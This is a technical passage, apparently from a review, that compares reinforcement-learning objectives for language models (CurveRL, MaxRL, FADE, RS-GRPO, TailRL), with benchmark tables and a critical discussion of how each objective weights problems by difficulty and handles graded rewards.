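The histogram has to come from earlier versions of the model. If F described the current model exactly, F(p) would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of log F(p) would be −1 however good the model was. CurveRL therefore has no fixed objective, and each step improves the model relative to its recent versions.

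With three further maths tests from the paper's appendix added to the main five, the average percentages are:

| | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.2 | 34.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 38.6 | 26.7 | 51.0 |
| CurveRL | 17.2 | 40.7 | 26.0 | 54.4 |

CurveRL keeps its lead in coverage, but its accuracy on the larger model was slightly below MaxRL's because it scored lower on the three additional tests (24.9% against 27.1%). Its gains also depend on how many batches the histogram covers. On five tests with the smaller model, CurveRL led MaxRL on pass@64 by 2.7 points when the histogram covered ten batches, but by less than one point when it covered 1 or 50.

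Sun and colleagues found that CurveRL favoured hard problems more strongly than the 1/p weight does. This might mean that log-likelihood gives hard problems too little weight for good coverage. But with eight rollouts, MaxRL's average weight levels off at about seven however small p is, so a steeper rule may only be compensating for the truncation. An experiment with many more rollouts could distinguish these explanations.

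### Separating successes from failures

Decugis and colleagues, writing in July 2026, argue that difficulty is only one of the things an algorithm's advantages control. They write the update for a problem as

m_S × (average score function of correct rollouts) − m_F × (average score function of incorrect rollouts).

The two multipliers, which they call masses, set how strongly the update reinforces successes and suppresses failures. On average, the first score function is ∇p / p and the second is −∇p / (1−p), so the weight function is

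w(p) = m_S/p + m_F/(1−p).

| Method | m_S | m_F | w(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, mean-centred only | p(1−p) | p(1−p) | 1 |
| MaxRL | 1−p | 1−p | 1/p |
| Power rule with exponent a | p(1−p)^a | p(1−p)^a | (1−p)^(a−1) |
| Asymmetric GRPO | p(1−p) | p(1−p)/δ | 1−p + p/δ |

The power rule is the pass@k objective with k = a, up to a constant. The last row shows that the emphasis on failures is not independent of difficulty, as the paper suggests. Doubling the failure mass (δ = 0.5) gives w(p) = 1 + p, which favours easy problems.

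In the paper's experiments, reinforcing successes more strongly than failures made the model's outputs lose variety quickly. The paper's explanation is that correct solutions resemble each other, but its formula for the effect doesn't support this, because the extra term has the wrong sign and predicts more randomness when successes dominate. The finding therefore rests on the experiments. Suppressing failures more strongly gave fast early progress, but the change in the model's output layer became concentrated in a single direction, and pass@100 eventually fell.

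Focusing on hard problems has another drawback. The model may learn more from each hard problem, but when a few problems have large weights, the rest of the batch contributes little to the update. A standard measure of the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight on each problem. Suppose a batch has 100 problems, 90 with a success probability of 0.5 and ten with a success probability of 0.01. The effective number is 100 under expected reward and 14 under log-likelihood.

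FADE adjusts both emphases during training. It uses the power rule with

a = 3(1−p̄)/(2p̄), limited to between 1 and 3,

where p̄ is a running average of the success rate. It therefore starts close to a pass@3 objective and approaches expected reward as p̄ reaches 0.6. When the model's randomness falls below a target, FADE also begins to suppress failures more strongly. The table gives percentages on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 programming problems.

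| | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 29.4 | 55.8 | | |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Asymmetric GRPO, δ = 0.5 | 35.7 | 60.5 | | |
| Power rule, a = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

FADE had the best scores here, but its pass@1 lead over the next best method was smaller than the reported standard deviations, which were 1.0 or more. On the larger v5 set, the fixed power rule matched FADE at 7B. On AIME 2025 at 32B, a fixed asymmetric rule had a higher pass@1 than FADE, 58.7% compared with 52.7%.

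REINFORCE and mean-centred GRPO, in the first two rows, have the same ideal objective, yet their accuracy differed by eight points. Noise and the treatment of failures can evidently matter more than the choice of h. The paper reports no accuracy figures for MaxRL, so it doesn't test log-likelihood directly.

### What each condition favours

A high exponent is a better choice when the initial success rate is very low and reference answers are available, as Lin and Ie's cold-start experiments showed. With only a verifier, the exponent cannot help until some rollouts succeed. At moderate success rates, there is less reason to emphasise hard problems strongly. On the same programming test, Decugis and colleagues' 7B model, which started with a success rate of about 0.3, gained from the power rule with a = 2, but the 32B model, which started at about 0.5, did not. The models also differed in size,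 so the starting rate may not fully explain the result.

Unreliable labels are a reason to use an exponent below 1. In Lin and Ie's FinQA test, wrong training answers lowered accuracy far more at q = 1 than at q = 0.75, though most of the figures come from single runs. A faulty verifier may pose a similar risk. If only one rollout in a group of 16 passes, and it passes by mistake, MaxRL gives it nearly four times the advantage that GRPO does.

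The choice between reward maximisation and maximum likelihood matters less when the rollout budget is small, because with eight or 16 rollouts MaxRL only partly approximates maximum likelihood. A developer with a small budget may gain more by moving rollouts from easy problems to hard ones, as SERA does, than by raising the exponent. Maximum likelihood is more attractive with larger budgets, since MaxRL's lead over GRPO in coverage on grade-school maths grew with the number of rollouts.

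If users will see a single answer, expected reward matches the goal by definition, but it may not be the best objective to train on. MaxRL usually equalled or slightly beat GRPO on pass@1, and Lin and Ie usually found q = 0.75 more accurate than q = 1. An intermediate exponent is a reasonable first choice, though nobody has compared 0.75 with 1 using a verifier alone. If a system will draw many samples and a reliable checker will pick the winner, the evidence favours likelihood or a steeper objective. Without a checker, raising a correct answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% seldom changes a majority vote. With the 1.7B model, however, CurveRL's majority vote was more accurate than MaxRL's, at 78.8% against 77.2% on MATH-500 and 23.3% against 16.7% on BRUMO 2025, a competition set so small that the gain is two questions.

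## Rewards that are not pass or fail

Many tasks have graded rewards. A rewritten program may run slightly faster or much faster, and a path through a maze may be short or long. The results so far do not carry over directly to these tasks, because they rely on expected reward being a probability. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is the probability that the rollout is correct, so its logarithm is a log-likelihood. If a rollout can also score 0.4, expected reward is an average score rather than the probability of a correct rollout.

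### The position of zero

One can still maximise the logarithm of the average reward, log E[r]. Dayan and Hinton did this by treating each reward as a probability of success. But this objective depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose model A always earns 1 on an easy problem, while on a hard problem it earns 0.4 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. Model B always earns 0.4 on both problems.

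| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of E[r] | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Average of log E[r] | −1.61 | −0.92 |
| Average of E[r] after adding 1 to every reward | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| Average of log E[r] after adding 1 to every reward | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Model A scores higher on expected reward both before and after the change. On the logarithm, model B scores higher before the change and A does after it, although the task is the same. For model A, the hard problem gets 25 times the weight of the easy one before the change and less than twice the weight after it.

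Some graded scores have a natural zero. The probability that a model assigns to the reference answer after a rationale is one example, since its average is exactly p. A blog post, *Rollout likelihood generalization of maximum likelihood reinforcement learning*, extends this idea to predicting numbers. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the true value is 55 times as likely under a rollout that misses by 1 as under one that misses by 3, so the closer rollout gets 98% of the weight when the two are compared. The post derives an unbiased estimator for the truncated objective but reports no experiments.

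*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests log E[r] in an appendix, using advantages of (r − r̄)/r̄ as before. The task was a maze in which a path of length L earned

(T − L)/(T − shortest length),

where T is the maximum length allowed. With a 16-million-parameter model and 16 rollouts per maze, MaxRL beat GRPO by a large margin on both the average reward and the best reward among 32 attempts. Both were still rising for MaxRL when training ended, whereas GRPO's best-of-32 reward had collapsed.

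The position of zero matters here too. If the shortest path has 30 steps, a path of 45 earns 0.5 when the length limit T is 60 and 0.83 when T is 120. Raising T would therefore weaken MaxRL's emphasis on hard mazes, but would not affect GRPO's advantages, which stay the same when all the rewards in a group are shifted or rescaled.

### Exponential utility

An older objective from the study of risk, which Sun and colleagues also use, avoids this dependence on zero:

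(1/b) log E[exp(b r)], with b above 0.

Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the objective, so it does not change which model is better. The objective approaches the expected reward as b goes to zero. As b grows, the largest exponential dominates the average, so the objective approaches the highest reward the model can produce.

At any finite b, this is a log marginal likelihood of the RL-as-inference kind, as Ding and Soricut's objective is at b = 1. If output y counts as optimal with probability exp(b(r(y) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward, then the model's overall probability of optimality, P(O = 1), satisfies

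(1/b) log E[exp(b r)] = r_max + (1/b) log P(O = 1).

At b = 2, outputs with rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 count as optimal with probabilities 0.14, 0.30 and 1. At b = 8, the first two probabilities fall to 0.0003 and 0.008, so the task is almost pass/fail, with only the best output passing. The factor 1/b also shrinks the gradient when b is large.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used this objective to stop a model from settling on mediocre answers. They first tested it on a choice among 100 actions, where the best action earned a reward of 1 and another earned 0.6. The policy started out concentrated on the 0.6 action and stayed there unless b was at least 4, in which case it moved to the best action.

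They also prove that an ordinary policy-gradient step can lower the probability of the best action, because a mediocre action that has above-average reward may gain more. A large enough b prevents this, but increasing b further makes each step smaller. The proofs use exact gradients, so they do not cover the case where the model never samples the best action.

Their language-model method, RS-GRPO, gives each rollout the advantage

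(1/b) (exp(b r) / average of exp(b r) − 1).

The experiments used mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards, so they test another weight function rather than graded rewards. At b = 2, a problem with p = 0.01 gets 3.9 times the weight of one with p = 0.5. At b = 8 the ratio is 48, close to the ratio of 50 under log-likelihood. The table shows average percentages over six tests for b = 2. The GRPO baseline subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, so it maximised expected reward.

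| Model and training set | GRPO, pass@1 | RS-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@32 | RS-GRPO, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

RS-GRPO improved coverage in every row and accuracy in all but one. Directly maximising pass@4 gave the 7B model better coverage on DeepMath (51.0%) but lower accuracy (26.2%). With more than 256 attempts, RS-GRPO trailed the original model for two of the five models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

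Jiang and colleagues also tried starting with a high b and lowering it, and giving harder problems a higher b. Neither gave better pass@1 than a fixed b of 2. This is some evidence against reducing the emphasis on hard problems as training proceeds, although these models' success rates did not start near zero.

### A likelihood for every reward threshold

Exponential utility requires a choice of b, and multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on training as multiplying b by 10, apart from the size of the updates. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this choice by turning a graded reward into many pass/fail events. For each threshold τ, a rollout passes if its reward exceeds τ. Let p(τ) be the probability of passing. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward is the area under the curve of p(τ), and their method,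 TailRL, replaces p(τ) with its logarithm:

expected reward = ∫ p(τ) dτ

TailRL objective = ∫ log p(τ) dτ,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model earns a reward of 0 with probability 0.5, 0.4 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.01. Then p(τ), the probability that the reward exceeds τ, is 0.5 for thresholds below 0.4 and 0.01 for those above. The expected reward is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.206, and the TailRL objective is 0.4 log 0.5 + 0.6 log 0.01 = −3.04. The gradient weights each threshold by 1/p(τ), which is 2 for the lower thresholds and 100 for the upper ones. With pass/fail rewards, p(τ) equals the pass rate p at every threshold, so the objective is log p.

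Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the objective, because it only adds thresholds that every rollout passes, and these contribute log 1 = 0. Rescaling the rewards rescales the objective. However, the spacing of the rewards matters. If the middle reward were 0.9 instead of 0.4, the easy thresholds would cover 90% of the range instead of 40%. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight is equivalent to changing this spacing.

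They justify the name "likelihood" by imagining an audit. An auditor sets many evenly spaced thresholds and draws a new rollout for each, and the model passes only if every rollout beats its threshold. The TailRL objective is the log-probability of passing, divided by the number of thresholds, in the limit of many thresholds. Since nobody observes such an audit, Davis and Recht's objection to calling log p a likelihood is stronger here.

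The link to repeated sampling is more concrete. The best of k rollouts exceeds τ with probability 1 − (1−p(τ))^k, so applying the MaxRL series at each threshold gives

TailRL gradient = Σ (1/k) ∇(expected best reward among k rollouts).

As in MaxRL, N rollouts give an unbiased estimate of the first N terms, or N − 1 after subtracting the mean. At each threshold, the estimator divides one unit of credit equally among the rollouts that pass. After sorting the rewards from lowest to highest, each rollout's weight is the previous rollout's weight plus

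(its reward − the previous reward) / (number of rollouts from this one upwards).

Suppose four rollouts have rewards 0, 0, 0.4 and 1. The two with nonzero rewards split the first 0.4 of credit equally, and the best one also gets the remaining 0.6, so the weights are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The next table gives the resulting advantages, with TailRL's scaled to match MaxRL's in the pass/fail case.

| Reward | Expected reward | log E[r] | Exponential utility, b = 2 | TailRL |
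|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | −1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.77 | 2.20 |

The average reward and its logarithm both reinforce the mediocre rollout because it beats the average, while exponential utility and TailRL suppress it. Taking the logarithm only rescales an input's gradient, whereas the other two objectives change its direction.

### What TailRL did in experiments

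The first experiment trained an image model to draw a box around an object. The reward was the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. The model chose from 6.25 million possible boxes, few enough to compute the TailRL objective exactly. Trained on this exact objective, the model matched or beat models trained directly on the correct coordinates. When sampling was used instead, TailRL with 16 rollouts per image outperformed GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.

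Ramasubramanian and colleagues also tested the simpler approach of choosing one threshold and using MaxRL. The table gives the approximate percentage of images on which the overlap exceeded each level.

| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL, pass above 0.5 | 78 | 30 | 2 |
| MaxRL, pass above 0.75 | 78 | 63 | 24 |
| TailRL, graded overlap | 78 | 63 | 39 |

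A single threshold gives the model no reason to improve a box that already passes.

In the second experiment, a small model wrote paths through mazes and earned partial credit for getting closer to the goal. Its initial chance of finding a shortest path ranged from about 0.01% to 0.8% across starting points. TailRL learned from the weakest starting points, where GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably. The methods differed less when the model started with a higher success rate. Even TailRL needs some successes to learn from. At an initial rate of 0.024%, it needed 16 rollouts per maze and learned almost nothing with four. With 256 mazes per batch, 16 rollouts per maze would produce about one shortest path per step at first.

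The third task was clicking on the right part of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO produced similar pass@1 when used to train vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with eight attempts on the smaller model and four on the larger. Each method had a single training run, and benefiting from the smaller number of attempts requires some way of recognising the correct click.

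In the last experiment, Qwen3-1.7B rewrote slow C++ programs to make them faster. The reward was the speedup if the rewrite passed every test and 0 otherwise, so copying the original program guaranteed a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, with over 98% of rollouts correct and an average reward just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. On test problems, its best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speedup, while the other two models never beat the original program.

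TailRL thus beat GRPO and RLOO on expected reward itself. Its final model has a higher expected reward than one that copies, so the problem was how training proceeded rather than the objective. Copying was a local optimum, like the action worth 0.6 in Jiang and colleagues' test.

The speedups do not necessarily reflect better algorithms. In one published example, TailRL made a program 27 times faster without changing its algorithm. The main changes were to how the program read input, printed output and initialised memory, so much of the gain probably came from removing fixed start-up overhead.

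Programs computed the rewards with little or no error in all four experiments. A learned reward model sometimes gives a bad rollout a very high score, and TailRL would amplify these rare, high-scoring rollouts.

### Several turns and reused rollouts

TailRL extends MaxRL to graded rewards, but its experiments also did not cover multi-turn tasks or off-policy training, in which a model learns from rollouts produced by an earlier version of itself.

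In a multi-turn task, a model may act on a website or talk to a user, so the outcome depends partly on chance. This randomness need not change the objective if the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. The environment's probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the score function. For a single task, the policy with the highest probability of success p also has the highest log p.

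Graded rewards bring back the lottery problem of the RL-as-inference framework. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The safe action has the higher expected reward, but the policy that maximises the TailRL objective gambles 56% of the time and earns only 0.28 on average. Under exponential utility, the safe action is optimal at b = 2 and the gamble at b = 8. Ramasubramanian and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward depends only on the input and the model's output.

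Tasks with many steps also often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. Under exponential utility this amounts to lowering b at every step, so the best action can depend on the time as well as the state. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) describes a 1975 formulation by Porteus that requires consistency between steps and leads to a Bellman-type equation. The paper develops what it calls the first Q-learning-style algorithms for exponential utility with discounting.

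Off-policy training raises a different difficulty. MaxRL's proof assumes that the rollouts come from the current model. The usual correction multiplies each rollout's contribution by its probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Applied to MaxRL before the baseline, this gives a mean update of

w(p_old) ∇p,

where p_old is the earlier model's success probability. The direction for each problem is right, but the weight is out of date. If p has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, the log-likelihood weight is still 100 when it should be 50.

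Clipping adds another distortion. In PPO, which GRPO is based on, a token stops contributing once its probability has moved past a set limit in the direction its advantage pushes it. Rare successes would probably reach that limit first, because MaxRL gives them the largest advantages. Jiang and colleagues trained with clipping, using DAPO's looser upper limit, but they used the same settings for every method, so their results do not isolate its effect.
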